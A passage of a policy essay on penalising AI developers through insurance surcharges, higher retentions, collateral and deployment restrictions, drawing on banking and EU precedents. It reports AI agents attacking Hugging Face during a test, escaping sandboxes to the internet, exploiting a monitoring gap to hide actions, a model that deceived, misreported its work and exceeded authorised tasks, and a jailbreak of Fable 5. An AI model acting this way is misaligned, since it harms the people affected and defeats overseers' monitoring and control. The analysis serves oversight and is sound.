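The last two rows come from Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Their rates are not directly comparable with the older ones, because in 2011 the FDIC changed what it applies its rates to, as Congress had directed. The FDIC took comments on the proposal until August 31, according to Orrick.

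The nine cells are no longer used, and since 2016 a formula has set small banks' rates from their finances and examiners' ratings, based on the estimated chance of failure within three years. A worse rating therefore raises a bank's rate somewhat instead of making it jump, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (2016) explains. The June proposal would also reward large banks for a specific precaution, cutting their rates by half a basis point if they set up a virtual data room to help the FDIC sell them after a failure, according to S&P Global. A bank that pays premiums on $200 billion would save $10 million a year.

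None of this shows that the premiums made banks safer. In the FDIC's data, capital and examiners' ratings predicted failure, which is a reason to base premiums on them, but the differences in premiums were small. When the FDIC gave examiners' rating of a bank's management a quarter of the weight in its 2007 formula, two trade associations and a small bank told GAO that they questioned the rating's inclusion or weight.

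An AI backstop could avoid one of the FDIC's problems by setting surcharges in dollars or as a share of revenue. Surcharges set as a percentage of the premium would fall to zero if the fund reached its target and stopped charging premiums.

### Flood insurance probation

The National Flood Insurance Program uses a surcharge as a formal step before exclusion. It offers federal flood cover in towns that agree to regulate building in flood-prone areas. If a town fails to enforce its rules, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, can put the town on probation, but must first give the town and its policyholders 90 days' notice. Each policy sold or renewed during probation costs an extra $50 a year, an amount that dates from 1992. If the town still does not correct the problems, FEMA can suspend it, and nobody there can buy or renew a federal flood policy.

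At $50 per policy, the surcharge raises $20,000 a year in a town with 400 policies. That is less than a building inspector's salary, so the town would save money by not employing one even if it paid the surcharge itself. Instead, its residents pay, including those who built their houses to the required standard. The surcharge can work only if they complain to the officials who caused it, and the letter announcing the probation may matter more than the $50. The charge per policy is also the same however serious the town's failures are.

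A surcharge would reach the responsible party more directly, because the AI developer that committed the breach would also be the one billed. The developer might still try to pass the surcharge on to customers. A lump sum would make this harder than a charge per user, because it does not change the cost of serving one more customer. Competitors that had not committed a breach would not face the charge, which would limit how far the developer could raise its prices.

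Shareholders would therefore bear most of a lump-sum surcharge, and the managers who decided to skip a test might bear very little, especially at a start-up whose investors are willing to supply more cash. Announcing surcharges publicly could partly make up for this by giving customers and investors a reason to ask what had gone wrong. The FDIC restricted disclosure of a bank's risk classification because it was based partly on confidential ratings, whereas FEMA tells flood policyholders about probation.

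### How large a surcharge must be

A developer that cares only about money will commit a breach if it expects to gain more than it will pay. Call the gain G, the chance that the supervisor detects the breach d, and the surcharge S. The developer expects to pay d × S, so the surcharge deters the breach only if:

S ≥ G ÷ d

The hypothetical developer introduced at the start has a new release worth $500 million a month. Its backstop conditions require a safety test that takes two months, so skipping the test gains it $1 billion. If the supervisor has a 50% chance of finding out, the surcharge must be at least $2 billion to offset that gain, almost seven times the $300 million annual premium. Doubling the premium for a year would cost the developer only $150 million on average, or 15% of its gain.

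The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table gives the smallest surcharge that would deter the breach.

| Gain from the breach | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $200 million | $111 million |
| $500 million | $5 billion | $1 billion | $556 million |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1.1 billion |

The gain is $1 billion only if the developer would lose two months of sales permanently, for example because a competitor's next model will replace this one on a fixed date. If the model will instead sell for a full year whenever it comes out, the test delays $6 billion of sales by two months, which costs the developer about $100 million at a discount rate of 10% a year. A surcharge of $200 million would then be enough. Developers in a close race would therefore need much larger surcharges than developers with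 a comfortable lead.

Deterrence depends as much on the chance of detection as on the size of the surcharge. Better inspections that raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90% would cut the necessary surcharge from $2 billion to $1.1 billion. But the developer acts on its own estimate of that chance. If it thinks it has only a 20% chance of being caught, the surcharge must be $5 billion, whatever the true chance is.

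A breach can also cost the developer money in other ways. If its discovery would drive away customers worth $800 million, the supervisor can reduce the surcharge by that amount, from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. But if customers depend on the developer's models, few might leave, so the supervisor risks subtracting too much.

Surcharges suit missed deadlines best. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. The supervisor will always notice if the report does not arrive, so a surcharge slightly above $5 million, which is less than 2% of the premium, removes the saving from skipping it. But a developer might skip the audit because it expects the auditor to find a problem that would delay a $1 billion release. The surcharge would then have to match the value of hiding the problem, which the supervisor cannot know. A small surcharge that grows each month would deal with ordinary lateness, but the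 supervisor should not treat payment as permission to go without an audit.

### What a higher retention adds

A higher retention does not depend on the supervisor detecting each later breach. Once it is in force, the developer knows that it will pay more if its models cause a large loss, whether or not anyone has noticed the carelessness that led to it. Suppose a breach adds a probability p of a loss larger than the retention R. The developer pays R when the loss occurs, and other layers pay the rest. The breach therefore adds this much to its expected costs:

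Expected cost = p × R

If p is 1% and the retention is $500 million, the expected cost is $5 million. Raising the retention to $5 billion increases the expected cost to $50 million, which is still only a twentieth of the $1 billion the developer would gain by skipping its test.

The higher retention matters only if the loss exceeds the old retention. With p still at 1%, the expected cost changes as follows.

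| Size of the loss | With a $500 million retention | With a $5 billion retention |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| $2 billion | $5 million | $20 million |
| $20 billion | $5 million | $50 million |

For a $300 million loss, the developer already pays the full amount under the lower retention, so raising it adds nothing. For a $20 billion loss, a higher chance that the breach causes the loss would change the result more than a moderate rise in the retention. If that chance were 20%, a $5 billion retention would cost the developer $1 billion on average, enough by itself to deter it from skipping the test. At 1%, the retention would have to be $100 billion, which is more than the developer earns in a year.

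If the supervisor used both sanctions, the developer would compare its gain with d × S + p × R. With a 50% chance of detection and a 1% chance of disaster, the higher retention reduces the necessary surcharge from $1.99 billion to $1.9 billion, so it can replace only a small part of the surcharge for this breach. It is more useful for influencing the many small decisions that affect safety but that no supervisor could list or inspect.

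A larger retention also shifts losses to the developer from others who would otherwise pay them. A $5 billion retention would replace any private insurance that covered losses between $500 million and $5 billion, along with part of the industry pool. This protects careful competitors that pay into the pool, but it gives insurers and competitors less reason to watch the developer. The supervisor would have to make up for the lost scrutiny with its own inspections.

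The developer must not be able to insure the extra retention cheaply elsewhere, or the sanction would cost it only a premium. Large companies sometimes insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent. This does not defeat the sanction, because the loss stays within the group. But Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a captive isn't independent enough to restrain its parent.

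### The deductible in terrorism insurance

A retention can grow with the size of the firm that bears it. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, for example, an insurer's deductible is 20% of the premiums it earned in the previous year on the lines of business that the programme covers. Congress raised the percentage in stages from 7% in 2003 to 20% in 2007. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

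If an insurer with $1 billion in premiums owes its customers $700 million after an attack large enough to qualify, it pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million. An insured business claims from its insurer and does not have to wait for the insurer and the government to divide the bill.

The law sets the deductible at the same percentage for every insurer, however carefully it chooses its customers, so the deductible is not a penalty. But an AI backstop could use a similar percentage as its normal retention and raise it after a breach. The supervisor would have to choose carefully what the percentage applies to, because 20% of the hypothetical developer's $300 million backstop premium is only $60 million, while 20% of its revenue is $12 billion. A normal retention of 1% of revenue would be $600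 million, and it would double if the developer's revenue did.

The insurer's 20% share of losses above the deductible may be even more useful. If the developer kept its $500 million retention but also had to pay 5% of everything above it, it would owe about $3 billion for a $50 billion disaster and $5.5 billion for a $100 billion one. A breach that added a 1% chance of the disaster would then have an expected cost to the developer of about $30 million or $55 million. With a flat $5 billion retention, the expected cost would be $50 million in both cases, so the percentage share gives the developer a stronger reason to limit the damage from the worst disasters.

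### When the developer cannot pay

Insurers can bear a large deductible because the law requires them to hold capital against rare losses, but AI developers have no such requirement. If the hypothetical developer could raise only $3 billion after a disaster, a retention of $5 billion, or even $50 billion, would affect its decisions no more than one of $3 billion. With a $5 billion retention, a breach with a 1% chance of disaster would have an expected cost to the developer of $30 million rather than the intended $50 million. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and it would be worst for the developers with the least money.

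*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies do behave this way, including a study of oil and gas drilling that also found compulsory insurance can improve results. Requiring companies to hold enough assets is another remedy. Economic theory tends to favour asset requirements when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be. A developer has some control over both, since testing a model before release makes an accident less likely and a working shutdown procedure limits the damage.

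*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes capping a developer's liability well above what it could pay and requiring it to carry insurance. The developer would then bear the cost through its premiums, even though it could never pay the damages itself. This mechanism works if insurers will sell that much cover and adjust its price to how careful the developer is. Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mostly reduce how much AI work they do.

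The supervisor could instead require the developer to back a higher retention with collateral, meaning money or safe assets set aside in advance. Suppose the developer puts $5 billion into Treasury bonds that earn 4% a year, when it could have earned 12% by investing in its own business. It gives up 8%, or $400 million a year, even if no accident happens. That is eight times the $50 million expected cost of the retention. The collateral would work like a surcharge of about $33 million for each month the developer stayed in breach, except that the developer would get the $5 billion back at the end.

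The size of this effect depends on how short of money the developer is. If the gap between the two returns were only 2 percentage points, the collateral would cost $100 million a year. If the developer could not raise $5 billion at all, the requirement would in effect exclude it. The supervisor could accept a parent company's guarantee, as bank supervisors do under PCA, but an independent developer has no parent company to provide one.

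Investors might put up the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would place money in a separate legal entity, and a developer would pay them for taking the risk of losing it. If a defined disaster happened, the money would go towards the damages. The developer would pay a base rate plus a floating surcharge tied to an independent index of its safety practices.

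These bonds would make sure the money exists, but investors would bear the loss. The developer would have a reason to be careful only if its payments rose when its safety got worse, so the bonds could replace a retention only if the index worked. AI Frontiers estimates that a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the invested sum each year, so covering $5 billion would cost $500 million to $700 million a year. Under the proposal, five developers would pay only about $10 million each at first, which would support $350 million to $500 million in total. Even a surcharge of ten times that payment, or $100 million, would be a tenth of what the hypothetical developer gains by skipping its test.

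Raising a developer's retention can leave accident victims without full compensation. Suppose an accident does $4 billion of damage and the developer can pay only $1 billion. With a $500 million retention, the developer pays $500 million and the layers above pay the other $3.5 billion. If the supervisor has raised the retention to $5 billion, the entire loss falls on the developer, and victims are $3 billion short because of a penalty meant for the developer. The backstop should therefore pay victims in full first and then collect the developer's share. The public would then bear the risk that the developer cannot pay, which gives the supervisor a good reason to ask for collateral early.

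### Whether insurance makes developers safer

All these sums assume that developers respond to what they pay. Scholars disagree about how well insurers can use prices to make their customers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages developers to reduce risk. In a 2026 reply, Trout accepts part of their case. By default, insurance creates moral hazard. After attacks, some cyber insurers have also hired lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This makes a successful lawsuit less likely, but it also keeps the company from learning how to prevent the next attack.

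Trout defends insurance by arguing that developers already have poor incentives without it. They are racing for a very large market, and their competitors get much of the benefit of any safety research they pay for. A disaster at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each has a reason to leave precautions to the others. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from research that helped every developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that regulation by insurance has the most potential for rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders, because customers do little to punish a company for them.

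The best evidence in the 2026 article comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout says the insurers had the right order of magnitude. More recently, cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. These cases show that insurers can learn to price an unfamiliar risk. But a reactor changes much less from year to year than an AI developer's models do, and one good estimate is weak evidence. Trout works for AIUC, the AI insurer, although the research predates that job.

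Trout also argues that premiums can discourage excessive activity even if insurers price badly. A crude premium based only on a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models still rises when the developer does more. Such a premium does not reward care, so a backstop could leave the ordinary premium crude and use surcharges to penalize specific failures of care.

Setting a surcharge for a breach would be much easier than pricing the backstop's ordinary premium, which depends on the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate that well. The surcharge depends on what the developer gained from the breach and how likely it was to be caught. The supervisor could roughly estimate the gain from the developer's sales, and inspections would give some evidence of the chance of detection.

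Trout's 2024 proposal for a government programme would base developers' fees on a survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risks and predict the others' answers. The Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method meant to reward honest and careful estimates, would pay more for answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. Because developers would want to understate the risk, the programme could ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Part of the revenue would match developers' contributions to safety research.

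Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. The proposal also recommends basing fees on the computing power used in training. If the survey did not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, the fees could repeat the fault Trout finds in the nuclear fees, which gave operators no reward for care.

The sceptics' point about hidden evidence is more serious for surcharges. If a $2 billion surcharge led the developer to hide its breaches better, and the chance of detection fell from 50% to 25%, the expected cost of the surcharge would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. To restore the original expected cost, the supervisor would need to double the surcharge to $4 billion, which would give the developer a stronger reason to hide its breaches.

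A discount for developers that report their own breaches could break this cycle if the reduced surcharge meets two conditions. It must be less than a developer that has skipped the test expects to pay by staying silent, or the developer won't report. It must also be more than the $1 billion gain, or the developer could skip the test, report itself and keep a profit. With a full surcharge of $2 billion and a 50% chance of detection, staying silent costs $1 billion on average, so no reduced surcharge meets both conditions. With a full surcharge of $3 billion, staying silent costs $1.5 billion on average, so a reduced surcharge of $1.2 billion would work. A developer that gained nothing from an accidental breach and reported it promptly could pay no surcharge.

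### Charging a developer that is already weak

Surcharges may fall on the firms that can least afford them. When the FDIC set its 2007 rates, it estimated that the riskiest banks would have to pay about 100 basis points to cover the losses they were likely to cause, but it set their base rate at 40 because a higher one might have stopped a troubled bank from recovering. Some critics told GAO, which audits the FDIC, that low premiums could let weak banks stay open longer and lose more. FDIC officials replied that there were too few such banks for this to matter much.

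The objection is weaker for AI developers. An undercapitalized bank is by definition short of capital, but a developer can skip a safety test in its most profitable year. A $2 billion surcharge would equal about 12 days of the hypothetical developer's revenue, though the developer might have much less cash to spare after expenses.

A large surcharge could increase the risk of an accident if the developer is short of money. If it could raise $3 billion and the supervisor charged it $2 billion, it would have only $1 billion left to lose in an accident. Even with a $5 billion retention, a breach with a 1% chance of disaster would then cost it $10 million on average instead of $30 million. Its owners would have more reason to gamble, like the owners of an insolvent savings institution. The developer might also cut its safety staff to pay the surcharge.

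Collateral would be better in this case, because the money stays available for victims and the developer gets it back if it corrects the breach. But a developer that cannot spare cash for a surcharge may not have it for collateral either. The supervisor could instead take the surcharge in new shares, which would reduce the existing owners' stake without using the developer's cash. The government would then own part of a company it supervises and would profit from that company's growth, so it would have to sell the shares quickly or give them to an independent body to manage.

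## Restrictions on deployment and growth

A deployment restriction limits the release, expansion, use or training of an AI model. A developer can comply with one even if it cannot pay a surcharge. The restriction raises no money for the supervisor, but the developer loses sales while it lasts, and it can keep a dangerous model away from users while the developer corrects the breach. Prompt corrective action (PCA) restrains weak banks in a similar way by limiting their growth and new business.

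Most of the banks that PCA has restrained were small. The best-known growth limit on a very large bank came from a different law.

### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo, then the third-largest US bank, from growing. A scandal over the bank's sales practices had become public in 2016. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing its main risks, and its weak controls had kept reports of serious failures from reaching the board of directors.

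The Federal Reserve restricted Wells Fargo's growth under section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a general power to stop unsafe practices. The growth limit in prompt corrective action depends on a bank's capital, but the complaint against Wells Fargo was about its conduct. The bank consented, so the Federal Reserve did not have to prove its case at a hearing.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The cap applied to the average of the two latest quarters, so the bank could slightly exceed it in one quarter if its assets had been below the cap in the previous quarter. The cap covered the whole group, so moving loans into a subsidiary would not make room for new ones. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans.

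The bank had 60 days to submit two plans, one for better oversight by the board and one for managing compliance and operational risks. Outside experts had to review the results by September 30, 2018. The cap would end once the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the bank had carried them out, and the Federal Reserve was satisfied with the review. The order also required quarterly progress reports and a second outside review to test whether the improvements would last. Wells Fargo agreed separately to replace four directors by the end of the year.

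Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). It planned to cut corporate deposits and trading assets so that its core business could keep growing. The bank's estimate covered only the first year, and a growth limit usually costs more the longer it lasts. If a capped bank's rivals grow by 5% a year, they will be about 41% larger after seven years, while the capped bank will be the same size.

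On the day of the order, Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements. The asset cap lasted until June 3, 2025, six years and eight months after the deadline for the first review. The Federal Reserve left the rest of the order in force (*Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*, 2025) until March 2026, when it ended the order after the second review (Federal Reserve, 2026). Bloomberg called the cap an "unprecedented punishment" and reported that the bank's shares surged when it was lifted (*Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth*, 2025).

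The Federal Reserve thus kept a costly sanction in place for seven years on a bank more than nine times the size of Silicon Valley Bank, without interrupting service to depositors. But the pressure worked slowly. In a letter in June 2025, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed other agencies' complaints about the bank, including one over fraud on the payment service Zelle and a $35 million fine for failing investment clients. Some of that conduct may have predated the cap, so the list does not prove that the cap failed. The order let the Federal Reserve add restrictions if progress was poor, but did not require it to. A restriction on an AI developer would need a final deadline, which the cap lacked, as do the upper steps of the nuclear Action Matrix.

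Wells Fargo could also decide which business to shrink. A developer with a cap on total use might drop free users to make room for autonomous agents, which may earn more and could do more damage. An AI growth limit should therefore apply to the risky activity itself.

### Five restrictions on a developer

The sequence below is invented and runs roughly from the least to the most costly for the developer. The last three restrictions correspond only loosely to PCA measures.

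| Restriction | PCA counterpart | What it stops | How the supervisor could check | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new releases | Approval for new lines of business | New models and major upgrades | Public announcements and tests of the models on sale | Customers waiting for a better model |
| No new customers or tools for a model | Limit on asset growth | Wider use of a model already on sale | Account records and tool permissions | New customers, who may compete with existing ones |
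| Vetted users only | Ban on deposits from other banks | Use by the general public | Customer lists and identity checks | Ordinary users and small firms |
| Limits on internal use | Limits on dealings with affiliates | Risky use by the developer's own staff | Logs, inspectors and tests of the monitoring | Researchers, including safety researchers |
| Halt to training | Order to end an activity that is too risky | Building more capable models | Records of computing use at data centres | Future users and outside research partners |

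A ban on new releases is the easiest restriction to check, because developers cannot sell a model in secret. A developer could try to pass off a new model as an update to an old one, so the ban would have to cover every change to a model except security fixes.

The supervisor could decide how long to bar a developer's next release without knowing what a release is worth. Suppose a developer gains two months by skipping a safety test. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, a four-month bar on its next release removes the expected gain. At a 20% chance, the bar must last ten months. The calculation assumes that a month's delay hurts the developer as much on the next release as on the last.

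In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used outside tools when that was unsafe. Customers did not get the improvement they expected, but their existing service continued.

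A freeze on new customers and tools would give a developer more reason to correct the breach each month, even if the supervisor did nothing further. Suppose the hypothetical developer's revenue of $5 billion a month would otherwise grow by 3% a month, and a freeze on all its models keeps revenue flat. The developer would lose about $0.9 billion in revenue over three months, $3.3 billion over six and $13.1 billion over twelve, so doubling the length of the freeze roughly quadruples the loss. Cloud companies that resell the developer's models would also have to stop adding customers for them.

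The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can limit some of a model's functions to vetted users. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It planned to offer Astra generally but reserve the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, then extend them to others for defensive work. According to Fortune (2026), the first group included the US government and companies in an existing trusted-access programme, which OpenAI declined to name. The release was already several weeks late. A White House official said OpenAI had reported the delay to the government "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

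Even customers with access to such a model can lose some service. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, by misclassifying it as misuse.

None of these first three restrictions would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Limits on internal use would have been more relevant. A supervisor could stop staff from running a model with internet access, or allow it to run code only under monitoring. OpenAI adopted rules of this kind after the attack. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses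 about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

According to Mint, when a research model got round its network restrictions in September, the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule covers only the most serious alerts, so OpenAI did not necessarily break it. If the rule were a condition of the backstop, a supervisor could check the times in the logs.

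Logs alone would not be enough, so inspectors would also have to test the monitoring itself. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

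A halt to training is the most severe of the five restrictions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic chose partial halts in 2026. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28 but continued some smaller ones. After the September incident, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had its own agents attack its defences. Some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training.

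Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still awaited review. The company also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until the testers adopted stricter practices. In April, months before the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

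These pauses gave the companies time to find faults that their normal work had missed. But stopping every test would stop the ones that measure whether a model is dangerous, so a training halt should exempt closely monitored safety work. A halt would also be hard to verify. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, but the supervisor could not tell from a data centre's electricity use whether it was training a model or running one for customers. The supervisor would need the developer's computing records and the right to inspect its systems.

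The restriction should match the breach. An overdue audit could lead to a block on new releases, while a break-in during an internal test should lead to immediate limits on internal use, even if customers keep full service. Prompt corrective action gives supervisors a similar choice of measures for a significantly undercapitalized bank.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government imposed a far more abrupt restriction on two Anthropic models with the same underlying capabilities. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5 had more safeguards and was for general use.

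According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to require a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

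CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown, though Anthropic had little practical alternative. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available and called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The company supported a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

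The government lifted the restriction in stages. After two weeks it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called these organizations "certain trusted partners" in a letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

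Anthropic had by then added a filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and a federal testing centre had confirmed its strength. The company also agreed to share information about jailbreaks quickly, report malicious activity and let the government test future models before release. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so.

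The government improvised a series of steps but started with the harshest. PCA normally gives a bank at least 14 days to respond to a discretionary sanction, and the law specifies what can trigger one. The jailbreak would not have fit any of the four illustrative categories of breach either, because the model had not broken into another organization's systems and Anthropic had not concealed anything. Governments may still need to stop a dangerous model whose developer has broken no condition. That calls for a separate emergency power with its own safeguards, rather than a penalty.

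The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the only binding one among the main US restrictions of 2026.

| Restriction | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence | The Commerce Department ordered it | 18 days |
| Shutdown of both models for everyone else | Anthropic, in order to comply | About two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users, 19 days for Fable 5 |
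| GPT-5.6 for approved customers only | OpenAI, at the government's request | Temporary |
| Pause in reinforcement learning after the July attack | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for testers only | OpenAI | Until OpenAI expands access |
| Pause in training the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |
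| No October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No end date announced with the decision |

The companies made their choices under some government pressure. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. After June, every developer knew that the government could force it to withdraw a model.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

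European law has a more orderly procedure. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, allows the Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as measures the Commission can require and calls market withdrawal the most extreme. The Commission may start with a formal dialogue, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

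The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.8 billion for the hypothetical developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that informal technical discussions remain the first choice and that formal powers are available when those are not enough. Unlike PCA, Article 93 does not require the Commission to take any step at a particular time.

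The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Two weeks later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies but might delay them until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under Article 93 by then.

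### Dependent customers and competing developers

The loss of Fable 5 hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and the government gave no notice to the businesses that relied on it. Spencer Fane advises companies to keep a tested replacement from another developer, which is sensible but adds cost.

A limit on new activity avoids most of this harm. Wells Fargo's depositors kept their accounts, and when US rules bar a nursing home from admitting new residents, its current residents stay. A backstop supervisor could let existing customers keep using a model while barring new ones. But such a limit does not protect anyone from a model already on sale. If that model is the danger, the supervisor has to remove its risky tools or restrict the model to vetted users, with as much notice as safety allows.

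Restricting a developer also helps its competitors. This is a useful part of the penalty when a competitor has met its own conditions, because it rewards the more careful firm, but it is a problem when competitors are no safer. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have been in breach category 3 or 4, and restricting both could have sent customers to developers outside the scheme.

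Foreign competition is harder to deal with. In August a group of US senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese models with openly published weights. Published triggers and conditions for lifting a restriction would address part of that complaint by making government action more predictable. Another partial answer is to cover foreign developers too. The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the August requests also went to Chinese companies.

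A US backstop could similarly apply its release limits to every large developer that sells in the United States, but it could not stop a foreign company from training models abroad. A long halt to training would therefore give foreign rivals more of an advantage than a short delay to a release.

The voluntary pauses show that a leading developer can stop some work for a few weeks and still release a major model. They are weak evidence about longer restrictions, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure.

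Anthropic once committed to pausing training under some conditions, but reserved the right to revise that commitment if other developers did not keep similar ones. It dropped the commitment in 2026 and now wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Competition is therefore a stronger argument against restrictions that one company adopts alone than against rules that bind all the large developers.

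### Hidden work and open weights

A developer that cannot release a model may use it more heavily inside the company, where outsiders see less. Under European law, the Commission may be unable to act on such a model until it escapes. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

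A backstop's conditions could apply to internal use from the start, because developers would accept them in return for public insurance. The conditions would have to include contractors. Anthropic's three break-ins began in an outside evaluator's test environment, and the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records afterwards. The Wells Fargo cap is a useful precedent because it covered the entire group. A restriction could likewise apply to an AI model across subsidiaries, contractors and cloud providers. Enforcement would still depend on inspectors finding work that the developer wanted to hide, and a strict limit on releases would give the developer more reason to hide it.

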